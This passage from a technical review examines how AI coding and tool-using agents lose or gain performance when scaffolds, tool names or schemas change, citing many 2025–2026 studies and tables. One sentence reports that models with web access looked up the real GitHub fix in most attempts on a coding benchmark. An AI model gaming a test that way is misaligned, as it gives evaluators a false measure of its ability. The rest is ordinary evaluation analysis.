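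The same arithmetic weakens Peng and colleagues' suggestion that OpenHands transcripts transfer slightly better. The model trained on those transcripts scored 28.0% in mini-swe-agent, while the model trained on mini-swe-agent transcripts scored 19.0% in OpenHands. But mini-swe-agent being easier accounts for 6.7 points of that nine-point gap.

Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to differences in tool-call formats, the layout of results and the conventions of each turn. Their experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which mattered. Their tests of two other groups' models suggest that models can fail in more than one way. Scale-SWE produced malformed tool calls outside its own scaffold and got no valid score there. OpenSWE-32B still wrote valid calls, but it solved 54.9% of tasks in mini-swe-agent and only 3.6% in Kimi-CLI, a scaffold from Moonshot AI. Kimi-CLI alone can't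 fully explain the low score, since Peng and colleagues' own full model solved 45.0% of tasks there without having trained in it.

Some models lose much less performance when the scaffold changes. For example, Thangarajah and colleagues report that Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, an open model, solves 49.7% of tasks in OpenHands, the scaffold it was trained in, and 46.0% in Claude Code.

### Why a drop needs a comparison

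Some scaffolds are worse for a given model, however it was trained. Le and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in four scaffolds. One version had no extra training and the others had various kinds. Averaged over the versions, the solve rate was about three-quarters lower in Aider, another open-source coding scaffold, than in OpenHands (2.14% versus 9.27%). The versions' training made little difference, as the best and worst versions differed by only 0.91 points when averaged over the scaffolds.

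Thangarajah and colleagues tested two models that other groups had trained on OpenHands transcripts, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B and Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, along with the untrained model behind each. Subtracting the untrained model's drop in score from the trained model's gives a rough mismatch loss for each move between scaffolds. In this table, a negative drop means the score rose.

| Points lost on moving from OpenHands to | SWE-Lego | Its untrained base | Mismatch loss | Nebius | Its untrained base | Mismatch loss |
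|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8.4 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.3 |
| OpenCode | 44.2 | 10.6 | 33.6 | 13.9 | −2.4 | 16.3 |
| mini-swe-agent | 15.0 | 21.0 | −6.0 | 29.3 | 11.2 | 18.1 |

SWE-Lego lost 15 points in mini-swe-agent, but its untrained base lost 21, so the drop is not good evidence that SWE-Lego fits that scaffold poorly. It collapsed in OpenCode because it writes tool calls in a format that OpenCode cannot parse, which left most of its runs with no usable action. Converting the format might recover much of that loss, but it would not help a model that writes valid calls and still performs poorly.

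The fine-tuned models' scores vary over a wider range of percentage points across scaffolds than their base models' scores do, and Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence. But a weak model has fewer points to lose. Between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, the base Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% to 8.0%, losing 72% of its score, a larger share than any of the three models fine-tuned from it lost. The researchers also took most of the OpenHands scores from earlier reports, so different test settings may explain some of the gaps.

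The trained models also kept some of what they had learned. In five of the six moves in the table, they still solved more tasks than their untrained base did in the same scaffold. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode.

A mismatch loss can also occur when a trained model scores about the same in both scaffolds. According to *LEGO-RL* (2026), KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev solves 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands SDK and 66.8% in Claude Code. Before training, the model was about four points better in OpenHands. Training added 3.4 points in Claude Code, the scaffold its developers use to report results, and took away 0.4 in OpenHands. The resulting mismatch loss of 3.8 points is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers say they cannot isolate a cause.

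### Gains that stay mostly at home

Thangarajah and colleagues also ran their own training experiment. They put GLM-4.7, a large open model, inside Claude Code and kept 576 transcripts in which it first wrote a plan and then fixed the bug. After supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts, Qwen3-Coder-30B improved from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code. It improved much less in the two scaffolds it had not trained in, from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-swe-agent. So the training did not hurt performance in the other scaffolds, but the gains there were only about a sixth and two-fifths as large as in Claude Code. With 500 tasks, the true gain in OpenCode could easily be zero.

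The same model scored 54.6% in a newer release of Claude Code with updated tool schemas. What it had learned evidently did not depend on the exact details of the older release.

They think that planning explains much of the gap between scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, while OpenHands spreads planning through the run, so a model trained in one may not have learned the conventions of another. As evidence, they gave the untrained Qwen3-Coder a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its score in Claude Code rose by 15 points, more than the 8.4 points SWE-Lego lost when it was moved there. But a strong model's plan may contain much of the solution, and would help in any scaffold. The experiment shows that good plans matter a great deal, but not that unfamiliar planning conventions caused the drop.

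A fairer check has the model write its own plan both before and after training. Training then adds 7.6 points in Claude Code, 2.0 in OpenCode and 5.2 in mini-swe-agent. These gains are somewhat more even than those without plans, which fits the planning explanation, though the differences are small.

### A move that raised the score

Peng and colleagues also trained a personal assistant, Orchard-Claw, for jobs such as sorting an inbox. They tested it in two scaffolds: the simple loop that comes with the Claw-Eval benchmark, and ZeroClaw, which has features such as sub-agents and automatic compression of long histories. Orchard-Claw had three attempts at each task. It succeeded at least once on 59.6% of tasks in the simple loop and 73.9% in ZeroClaw, and it succeeded all three times on 31.7% and 41.0% of tasks, respectively.

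This result shows that changing the scaffold doesn't always hurt performance, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar scaffolds because Orchard-Claw had trained in both. The untrained model also did better in ZeroClaw, rising from 39.8% to 44.7% on the three-attempt measure, so ZeroClaw seems to be the better scaffold for this work. Subtracting that 4.9-point gain from the 14.3 points leaves 9.4 points that came with training.

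Peng and colleagues attribute those points to the model's practice with ZeroClaw's features. If they are right, the same fitting of model to scaffold that hurt performance in their coding experiment improved it here. But a stronger model might also make better use of extra features without having practised with them. To separate the two explanations, they would need to test a version trained only in the simple loop.

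### Adding information after training

Companies often improve a scaffold after they have finished training the model. Kim and colleagues tested whether this works as well as training with the better scaffold from the start. They used ALFWorld, the simulated household, and gave the agent one of three levels of information:

| Level | Tool descriptions | What the agent receives after each step |
|---|---|---|
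| Low | One line per tool | The goal, its location and what it observes |
| Middle | One line per tool | The same, plus a list of the tools it can use now |
| High | Detailed, including what must be true before each tool will work | The same as the middle level, plus what it is carrying |

The higher levels are somewhat artificial. The list of usable tools comes directly from the simulator, and few real workplaces could supply one.

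They trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 3,553 tasks, using two RL methods, and tested them on 274 others. One method, GRPO, gives every step in an episode the same credit. The other, GiGPO, also compares different actions taken from the same situation, so it can tell which steps helped. These are the results for the 7-billion model with GRPO:

| Success rate | Tested at low | Tested at middle | Tested at high |
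|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.4% | 16.1% | 29.0% |
| Trained at low | 55.6% | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| Trained at the level of the test | 55.6% | 76.2% | 77.9% |

Training with the informative scaffold beat adding it afterwards by 20.7 points at the middle level and 22.5 at the high level. The model trained at the low level scored about the same when it received more information, even though the same information had nearly quadrupled the untrained model's score.

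These two gaps are the largest of the eight that Kim and colleagues measured. Training with the informative scaffold was also better in the other six cases, which cover the smaller model and GiGPO, but by only 3.4 to 14.5 points.

Part of the advantage also reflects poor learning at the low level rather than mismatch loss. One type of task asks the agent to examine an object under a lamp. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO at the low level solved none of these tasks, whatever information it received later, while the versions trained at the higher levels solved 86%. This type makes up about 11% of the test and accounts for nearly half of each gap. The low-level model had never learned the task, so it had no skill to lose when the information changed. Testing a model trained at the high level on the low one would help separate poor learning from poor fit, but Kim and colleagues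 do not report that test.

They did try training the 3-billion-parameter model from the low level at a higher level for another 100 steps, 20% of the original amount.

| 3-billion model | Information added, no further training | After 20% more training | Trained at that level throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, middle | 57.5% | 58.2% | 61.7% |
| GRPO, high | 59.6% | 63.3% | 69.7% |
| GiGPO, middle | 69.3% | 71.5% | 83.2% |
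| GiGPO, high | 67.6% | 75.9% | 82.1% |

The extra training closed from about a sixth to just over half of the gap. It worked better at the high level, perhaps because the detailed descriptions gave the model more to learn from. Kim and colleagues did not try it on the 7-billion-parameter model, which had the two largest gaps, or extend it to see whether the rest of the gap would close.

### Changing the tool schema after training

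In their other main experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the level of information fixed and changed the tool schema. They trained all models with v1.0, where an agent walks to a drawer by calling `Go`. Version 1.1 only renames the tools and parameters, while v2.0 also merges tools, so that `Go` becomes one option of `ReceptacleControl`. The prompt always describes the current tools, so an agent that reads it has all the information it needs to use them.

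| 7-billion model | v1.0 | v1.1 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, low | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| Untrained, middle | 16.1% | 30.3% | 26.6% |
| Untrained, high | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| GRPO, low | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| GRPO, middle | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% |
| GRPO, high | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| GiGPO, low | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| GiGPO, middle | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% |
| GiGPO, high | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

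The model trained with GRPO at the low level of information fell from 55.6% in v1.0 to 2.7% in v2.0, below the untrained model's 13.5%. The untrained model did better with v2.0 than with v1.0 at every level of information, so the new schema is not harder in itself. Adding the untrained model's 6.1-point gain to the trained model's 52.9-point drop gives a mismatch loss of 59.0 points.

This is the worst case in the experiment. All the other trained 7-billion-parameter models stayed above their untrained counterparts in v2.0, though each lost at least 12 points. Renaming alone did little harm to the 7-billion-parameter model, but the 3-billion-parameter model was more fragile. When trained with GRPO at the low level, it fell from 56.0% to 19.7% with v1.1 and to 5.2% with v2.0.

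Kim and colleagues found that 81.2% of the calls the 7-billion-parameter GiGPO models wrote in v2.0 were invalid at the low level, and 75.1% at the middle level. The models invented tools that exist in neither the old schema nor the new one, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")`, so they were not simply repeating old calls.

The reward may have contributed to this. The models earned 10 points for a successful episode and lost 0.1 for each invalid action, so training pushed them toward calls that worked in v1.0. They didn't need to check the list of tools during training because it never changed.

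At the high level, 95.7% of the GiGPO model's calls had a valid format, but about a third of those were for actions that were impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a closed drawer. Success fell by 17.3 points. The model had adapted better to the new wording than to the new way of organising the actions.

Kim and colleagues conclude that training with an informative scaffold protects a model against changes of schema. The comparison between the low and high levels supports this for both RL methods. Results for the middle level are mixed. It held up best of all with GRPO, at 63.6%, but did hardly better than the low level with GiGPO. During the test, the high-level models were also given detailed descriptions, the list of usable tools and the object being carried. This extra information raised the untrained model's score by 22.3 points in v2.0, so some of the apparent protection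 probably comes from having a better scaffold during the test.

A further experiment, in which models were trained on one kind of task and tested on all six, has the same problem. After training only on tasks that involve two objects, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO solved 28.8% of the full test at the low level and 73.4% at the high level. The model trained with GRPO solved 33.1% and 50.6%. More information clearly helped with unfamiliar tasks, but the experiment can't separate its effect during training from its effect during the test.

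### An online shop, and larger models

Kim and colleagues repeated the schema experiment in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a request. The original schema has a search tool and a general `Click` tool. The new one splits `Click` into five specialised tools, such as `ChooseOption` for picking a size or colour, whereas the new schema in ALFWorld merged tools. The more informative scaffold adds a line listing the options selected so far.

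With GiGPO and the less informative scaffold, the 3-billion model's success rate fell from 54.7% to 33.5% under the new schema, and its average run grew from 5.0 turns to 10.6. With the more informative scaffold, which adds one line, success fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%, and runs grew from 5.4 turns to 7.4. With GRPO, the more informative scaffold also did better under the new schema, at 48.7% against 43.4%. The pattern therefore also appears outside the household tasks, even with such a small addition to the scaffold. Without results for an untrained model, it's unclear how much harder the new tools are in themselves.

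The repeated runs in these experiments appear to be tests of the same trained models. The results are stable across these runs, but training again might produce a model that behaves differently. This uncertainty matters most for the extreme results, such as the fall to 2.7%.

Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium-sized open models trained for a narrow set of tasks. Both models they trained are tiny by current standards, and they tested a stronger model, GPT-5 Mini, only without further training. Companies do use small models for repetitive tool calls, where cost and speed matter, so the results have practical uses, but they are weak evidence about a frontier model trained on many kinds of tools. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that its model's performance held up when only the scaffold changed, and credits the variety of tool schemas in its training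 data. That explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek did not compare the model with a version trained on a single schema.

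## Which changes to the tools do the damage?

Merging tools hurt Kim and colleagues' trained models far more than renaming them did, so the kind of change matters. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, compared many more kinds. They wrote 2,748 requests for simulated devices and services, such as thermostats, calendars and car navigation, with 168 operations in all. They then rewrote the tool list in 31 ways. A program translates every call back into the original operation, so each version allows the same actions and can reach the same results. One operation looks roughly like this in four of the versions:

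```
Original      set_thermostat(zone, mode, temperature)
Opaque name   fn_1748c5(zone, mode, temperature)
Merged        execute(operation="set_thermostat", set_thermostat::zone=...)
Transaction   begin, write zone, write mode, write temperature, commit
```

An agent solves a request only if it carries out exactly the right operations. If a call doesn't fit the schema, the agent gets an error message and can try again. Nine open models attempted every request in all 32 versions without training on the original. Their scores therefore show which schemas are hard in general. Measuring how much a learned habit adds to that difficulty requires models trained on the original.

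### Names and descriptions

Giving tools opaque names lowered the scores of eight of the nine models by at most three points, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54% to 27%. Removing the descriptions and keeping the names also did little harm. A tool's name and description usually give the same information, so a model can use the tool with only one of them.

That works only if the remaining name or description is informative. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), replacing function and argument names with uninformative ones lowered scores by about 3% on a set of tools with detailed descriptions. On two sets of more generic tools, scores fell almost to zero. Liu and colleagues removed the descriptions instead, on a public benchmark of tool calling called BFCL, and the newer Qwen3.5-27B's score fell by 23 points.

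A misleading tool name does more harm than an uninformative one. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports tests on RoTBench, a benchmark that corrupts tool lists to varying degrees. Models lost the most accuracy at two of its levels. At one of these, half of the items shuffle the names among the tools, so each name appears with another tool's description. Replacing all the names with neutral identifiers recovered accuracy at that level but lowered it on clean lists, where the names had been useful.

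Renaming tools can also help. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes a method that improves a small model's performance without retraining by giving tools the kind of names familiar from its pretraining, such as ascii_converter for a tool called Figlet. Three people with programming experience preferred the new names in over half of their comparisons and the originals in only about a tenth, so part of the improvement may come from the new names being clearer rather than more familiar to the model.

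All of these models were using the tools for the first time. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had trained on the tools before the change. One version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained with SFT and another with RL, both using 12 tools for looking up places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices in a map database. With the tools unchanged, the SFT version solved 82.3% of the test tasks and the RL version 91.4%, compared with 29.3% for the untrained model.

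Renaming the distance tool "Tool_a2fb" while keeping its description lowered the SFT version's score by 22.0 points and the RL version's by 3.5. Only about 28% of the tasks concern distances, so the SFT version must have failed most of the distance tasks it used to solve. Even inserting "1_" into the name of the adult ticket tool lowered the SFT version's score by 15.3 points and the RL version's by 0.5.

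Lv and colleagues think SFT ties each action to a memorised tool name, while RL penalises failed calls, which pushes the model to read the tool descriptions. The RL result fits this explanation well. But when the distance tool was given an opaque name, the untrained model lost 23% of its score and the SFT version lost 27%. SFT may therefore have preserved an existing weakness that RL mostly removed.

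The hardest naming test kept a tool's familiar name but changed its function, and gave the original function to a new tool. Averaged over three tools, the SFT version lost 32.5 points, the RL version 22.7 and the untrained model 8.5. In one run, the coordinate tool's new description stated that it returned only the Eiffel Tower's location, as a connection test. The model called it to find a different place and reported the result as the answer.

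### Call syntax and merged tools

Small syntax changes did almost no harm. When Lv and colleagues changed the keyword that introduces a call's parameters from "args" to "arguments", the SFT version lost 0.7 points and the RL version gained 1.0. The prompt showed the new format, so the models only had to copy it. When SWE-Lego collapsed in OpenCode, the whole format had changed.

Merging tools creates a harder syntax problem, because the model must specify in the arguments what it used to specify by choosing a tool. Liu and colleagues merged all the operations for each type of device into a single tool and tried three ways of passing the arguments. The flat form puts the operation's name in front of each argument. The nested form puts the arguments of all the operations into one shared object. The third uses a separate object for each operation.

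| Change in success, in points | Flat | Nested | Separate objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −1 | −64 | −2 |

No form is safe for every model. Even the newest open models lost around 60 points with the nested form, although it resembles the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One likely reason is that, while all three schemas can express the same actions, the nested form's shared object doesn't show which arguments belong to which operation.

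In many failures with the flat form, the model chose the right operation but called it directly (e.g. `set_thermostat`) instead of through `execute`. When Liu and colleagues carried out such calls anyway, success rose by 38 points for Qwen3-4B and 69 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Adding one sentence to the prompt to explain the convention recovered 28 points for Qwen3-4B.

Error messages probably help too. On four public benchmarks that gave no error message or second attempt after a wrong call, the flat merge lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 16 to 67 points, compared with one point on the simulated devices. The benchmarks also have different tools and tasks, so the missing feedback may not explain the whole difference.

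Splitting tools did much less damage than merging them, even when it produced ten times as many tools. Splitting did more harm in Kim and colleagues' online shop, perhaps because the model there had trained with the unsplit tool.

### More steps for the same action

Qwen3-4B's success fell from 77% to 28% when setting the thermostat took five calls: one to open a transaction, one for each of the three values and one to commit. It fell to 7% when the agent had to ask for the available operations and their arguments before using them. But it stayed at 77% when the agent had to look up a reference to the room and pass it to the thermostat tool, so an extra call is not harmful in itself.

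Qwen3-4B did understand the transaction, since it followed the protocol 97% of the time when given simple instructions that each needed one operation. It failed on full requests, most of which combine several operations, so its difficulty seems to be keeping track of the steps. The newer Qwen3.5 models handled all of these arrangements.

The largest loss came from a smaller experiment. Liu and colleagues studied failures on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and picked out three features of the interface that seemed to cause them. They tested each on 160 generated tasks with Qwen3-4B, keeping the meaning of the tasks fixed:

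| Change to the interface | Effect on exact success |
|---|---|
| A chain of three lookups replaces one composite lookup | −86.1 points |
| The tool list shows only the changes of state that are currently legal | +8.8 points |
| A policy rule moves from the system prompt to the tool it governs | 0.0 points |

A drop of 86.1 points means that the model solved at least 86.1% of tasks with the composite lookup and at most 13.9% with the chain. If the only new difficulty were getting three independent, equally hard lookups right in a row, the model's success rate on each would be at most about 52%, the cube root of 13.9%. That seems unlikely, because each lookup is simpler than the whole tasks it completed at least 86% of the time. More likely, it often failed to carry the result of one lookup into the next, or stopped before the end.

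This result may not apply far beyond the generated tasks. Liu and colleagues trained models on the two features that mattered and found no clear effect on τ²-bench. Transactions also did much less damage on the public benchmarks than on the simulated devices. They lowered Qwen3-4B's score by at most 12 points, though it started from a lower score there.

Trained models can keep old habits after a tool change without losing much accuracy. Lv and colleagues added tools that each did the work of two old ones. The trained models often ignored these shortcuts and made extra calls, but they stayed about as accurate as before because the old tools still worked. For the tool that finds a place's name from its location, the usage rate was 27.7% in the untrained model, 6.5% after RL and 1.0% after SFT.

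### Changed rules, and where the agent finds them

The adult ticket tool returns a discounted price, and the agent often has to work out the original one. Lv and colleagues changed the discounted price from 0.5 times the original, as it was in training, to 0.1 times, and said so in the tool's description. The RL version adapted fully, gaining 0.9 points, while the SFT version lost 13.4. Price questions make up about a third of the tasks, so the SFT version's success rate on those must have fallen by at least 39 points.

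In one failed run, the SFT version repeated the new rule correctly but then calculated with an old one. It wrote that 18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0. The right answer is 188, and 94 is the result of dividing by 0.2, the child discount in training.

A new rule can also appear partway through a task. In another test, a tool rejected a call with a message that one parameter now needed a different value. The RL version usually resubmitted the call with the new value. The SFT version tended to continue with its original plan, and in one run it looked up a phone number instead. Across three tools, the SFT version lost an average of 24.7 points and the RL version 7.6. The RL version lost points only on the distance tool.

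Lv and colleagues suggest that the SFT version ignored such messages because its training transcripts contained only successful calls, and so no cases in which a tool's reply should change the plan. If so, it matters a good deal whether a rule appears before the task begins or in an error message. Where the rule appears in the initial prompt may matter less, since moving the policy rule next to its tool made no difference for Qwen3-4B.

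### Reversing the order of the tools

Both training methods failed when the tools had to be used in a different order. In training, a place's name led to its coordinates, the coordinates to its phone number, and the phone number back to its name. Lv and colleagues then reversed this order, so an agent starting from a name had to find the phone number before the coordinates. The tool descriptions stated the new order.

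| | Original order | Reversed order | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3% | 20.2% | 9.1 |
| SFT | 82.3% | 39.7% | 42.6 |
| RL | 91.4% | 43.6% | 47.7 |

The mismatch loss is 33.5 points for SFT and 38.6 for RL. Both versions still beat the untrained model, but earlier SFT checkpoints did worse than it, scoring 13.4% after 400 steps and 15.1% after 600. The models often behaved as if the old connections between tools still existed. The RL version also went from 2.7 calls per task to 1.8.

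The reversal also renamed several tools, which probably accounts for some of the loss. But replacing a single name with a synonym lowered the RL version's score by at most 3.6 points, so the new names are unlikely to explain most of it. The exact size of the loss is less certain for SFT, because a summary table in the same paper gives a smaller drop of 28.0 for what it labels the same test.

RL helped the model read a new fact about one tool, but not rebuild a plan when the facts about several tools changed together. The reward may be part of the reason. It depended on the final answer and the format, and the same tool sequences worked throughout training, so the model could get the reward by memorising those sequences.

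### Does a list of valid actions create dependence?

Some scaffolds give the agent a list of valid actions at every step. This can help while the list is there, as the 8.8-point gain for Qwen3-4B shows, but a model trained with the list may do badly without it.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments and tested them in the others. One environment, BabyAI, is a simple grid world where the agent walks to objects and picks them up. It is the only one that lists the valid actions at each step. After training there, the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the WebShop online store fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues conclude that the model had come to depend on the list.

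Their other results fit this explanation poorly. None of the four other environments provides the list, so the model should have done worse in all of them, but it improved by 5.6 points in TextCraft, a crafting game, and by 1.6 in ALFWorld, and lost only 1.8 in a search task. The 3-billion-parameter model with the same training improved from 15.3 to 28.4 in WebShop, although it lost 8.7 points in ALFWorld. BabyAI and WebShop also differ in other ways, such as whether the agent needs knowledge of the world, and the researchers did not train a model in BabyAI without the list.

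In a small experiment, students at Stanford University trained two copies of the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI, one with a list of valid actions at every turn and one with only fixed examples of the action format. The first improved from 27.3% to 32.1% and the second to 32.3%. In ALFWorld, both scored 1.3%, the same as the untrained model, and adding a list of valid actions there changed nothing.

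This design is better for finding the cause, because only the list differs between the two training runs. But it had little chance of detecting the harm. A score of 1.3% is one game in 80, so it could hardly fall. The students also used neither the larger model nor WebShop, where the big drop occurred. Their training raised BabyAI scores by about five points, compared with 24.7 for the same size of model in Xi and colleagues' experiment. A model that learned so little may have had little chance to become dependent.

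In their most informative test, the students removed the list in BabyAI itself. The model trained with the list lost 4.8 points, the one trained without it lost 4.2, and the untrained model lost 8.5. Training with the list apparently did not make the model rely on it more. The test used only 50 games and one training run per condition, so it is only weak evidence against the dependence explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model's drop in WebShop remains unexplained.

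### Which changes training carries over to

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on the original schema alone and tested it on 11 changed ones. After SFT, the mismatch loss was 28 points when each device type had one merged tool and the agent saw the tools for all 12 types at once. The loss was 15 points for the extra lookup, 12 for transactions, and at most two for longer names, nested arguments, reordered arguments and missing descriptions. After RL, it was at most three points for any of the 11 changes.

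This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose RL-trained models lost much more performance when their tools were merged. But those models had also gained far more from RL than Qwen3-4B, which already solved 77% of the requests and gained only five points. A model that learns most of a task through one schema probably learns more behavior specific to that schema.

To see how far practice with changed schemas carries over, Liu and colleagues used SFT on seven kinds of change together and tested the model on others:

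| Schemas in the test | Change in success, in points |
|---|---|
| The changes used in training | +14.6 |
| A stronger version of one of them | +11.2 |
| New combinations of them | +8.8 |
| Tool discovery and one merged tool per device type | +1.2 |
| New ways of splitting and merging tools | −2.4 |

The model could handle new combinations of changes it had practised, but it improved almost not at all on unfamiliar kinds of change. In a similar test with RL on the public benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 3.0 points on practised changes and 0.3 on others.

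### The changes in order of damage

The next table ranks the main changes by the largest loss each caused in two of the models, Qwen3-4B as released and the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on the map tools. The ranking is rough because the tasks differ. It also understates the effect of changing a single map tool, because such a change affects only the tasks that need that tool.

| Change in success, in points | Qwen3-4B | Map model, SFT | Map model, RL |
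|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups replace one | −86.1 | | |
| Agent must ask which operations exist | −70 | | |
| One call becomes a transaction | −49 | | |
| Order of tools reversed | | −42.6 | −47.7 |
| All tools for a device merged, flat form | −41 | | |
| Familiar name, different job | | −32.5 | −22.7 |
| New value given in an error message | | −24.7 | −7.6 |
| Opaque name | −2 | −17.1 | −5.3 |
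| New rule in a tool's description | | −9.6 | +1.1 |
| Different keyword in the call | | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Policy rule moved next to its tool | 0.0 | | |

A model can usually adapt to a new keyword by reading the tool's definition, and to an opaque name if the description is good. After RL, it can also adapt to a new rule in a description. Merging tools or making the model ask for operations seems to do much more damage. But for Qwen3-4B, one sentence of explanation recovered 28 points with merged tools and 45 points when the model had to ask for operations, so much of that damage came from instructions that explained too little.

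Explaining a change helped much less when the change split one action into several dependent calls. A sentence describing the transaction protocol recovered only 6 of the 49 points lost, and the map models failed even when they were shown the reversed order. Nobody has tested whether an explanation would restore performance on the chain of three lookups.

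## How much do benchmark scores move when the same model changes scaffold?

Most researchers who study scaffold swaps test finished models without doing any training themselves. They report score changes ranging from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. Their results differ mostly because they chose different scaffolds and tasks, and because scores vary by chance between runs, a variation few of them measured.

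### Seven scaffolds on the same 350 tasks

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran each of three models in all seven scaffolds on 350 real GitHub issues. They ran every pairing three times, making 22,050 attempts. Most of the scaffolds are general-purpose assistants that also handle tasks such as scheduling and web browsing.

| Tasks solved | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
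|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7% | 45.1% | 74.9% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

The gap between the best and worst scaffold is 24.3 points for Qwen and 10.2 for each of the other models. Each score is an average over 1,050 attempts, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

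But much of the spread comes from GenericAgent and a version of it, Meta-Harness, which an automatic search improved using the test tasks themselves. Without these two scaffolds, the gaps shrink to 4.4 points for GLM, 10.3 for Qwen and 5.6 for DeepSeek. GenericAgent is also by far the cheapest of the seven scaffolds. With GLM, it cost $86 for the full set of tasks, compared with $389 for Hermes Agent.

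The way a scaffold connects to a benchmark can matter more than the scaffold itself. Zheng and colleagues first had GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw write out its changes as a patch, a text file in a strict format. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its patches could not be applied to the code. When the model edited the files directly and the benchmark software extracted the changes, the same model in the same scaffold solved 71.2%. A comparison that connects one scaffold well and another badly will measure the difference between the connections instead of the difference between the scaffolds.

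### A change that matters only when space is short

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of a coding scaffold called Yuj. The standard configuration keeps the whole conversation in the context window and stops the run when the window is full. The other starts shortening old tool results once the prompt fills half the window. It leaves the four newest results complete and keeps only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubles. In one run, this cut a 26,684-character result to 512 characters. The second configuration also intervenes when the model keeps repeating a failing command, and it blocks or corrects a few troublesome commands.

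Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three window sizes. Test success here is the share of each task's failing tests that pass after the agent's changes, averaged over the tasks.

| Context window (tokens) | Test success, standard | Test success, shortening | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 28% | 49% | 43 → 72 |
| 43,008 | 54% | 60% | 76 → 87 |
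| 262,144 | 69% | 69% | 102 → 101 |

With the smallest context window, the standard configuration often ran out of space before the model had finished. The model took about twice as many turns with shortening, so a large part of the gain came from being able to keep working. The extra features for repeated and troublesome commands were also on with the widest window, where scores didn't improve, which suggests that shortening caused most of the gain.

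With the smallest window, 34 tasks were solved only with shortening and 5 only without it. Each task had only one run per configuration, but this split is too lopsided to be chance. The effect was large with the smallest window and absent with the largest on these tasks, so testing a single window size can give a misleading estimate of how much scaffolds matter.

### Comparing a swap with a rerun

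A model doesn't solve exactly the same tasks on every run, even when nothing has changed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares the effect of changing scaffold with this run-to-run variation. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, and repeated many of the runs. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest of 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also attempted the other 447.

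The agents also had no internet access. In earlier runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the real fix on GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts.

Claude Code is the most elaborate of the three scaffolds, and mini-swe-agent is the simplest. On the larger set, their scores differed by at most two points for each of the four models, and the 90% confidence intervals exclude differences of more than five points. Averaged over the four models, the difference was 0.2 points, and the interval excludes a difference of more than two.

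Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same model in the same scaffold also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. These changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out in the total score.

Liu and Han tested whether each scaffold reliably solves its own set of tasks by comparing two runs with two Qwen models. In 12 cases, exactly one of two scaffolds solved the task in each run. The same scaffold succeeded both times in five of these cases, and a different one succeeded the second time in the other seven. This is about what chance would produce, but 12 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

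Liu and Han and *Claw-SWE-Bench* both tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its scores differed by up to 10.2 points across the seven general-purpose scaffolds in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, but on Liu and Han's larger set the intervals rule out a difference of more than 3.2 points between any two coding scaffolds. The tasks differ too, but the contrast suggests that well-developed coding scaffolds perform similarly on ordinary repairs, and that a wider selection of scaffolds includes some weaker ones.

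### How chance can look like a scaffold effect

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK. They ran each model once in each scaffold on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. Scores for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Without reruns, it's hard to know whether even the 8-point difference came from the scaffold or from chance.

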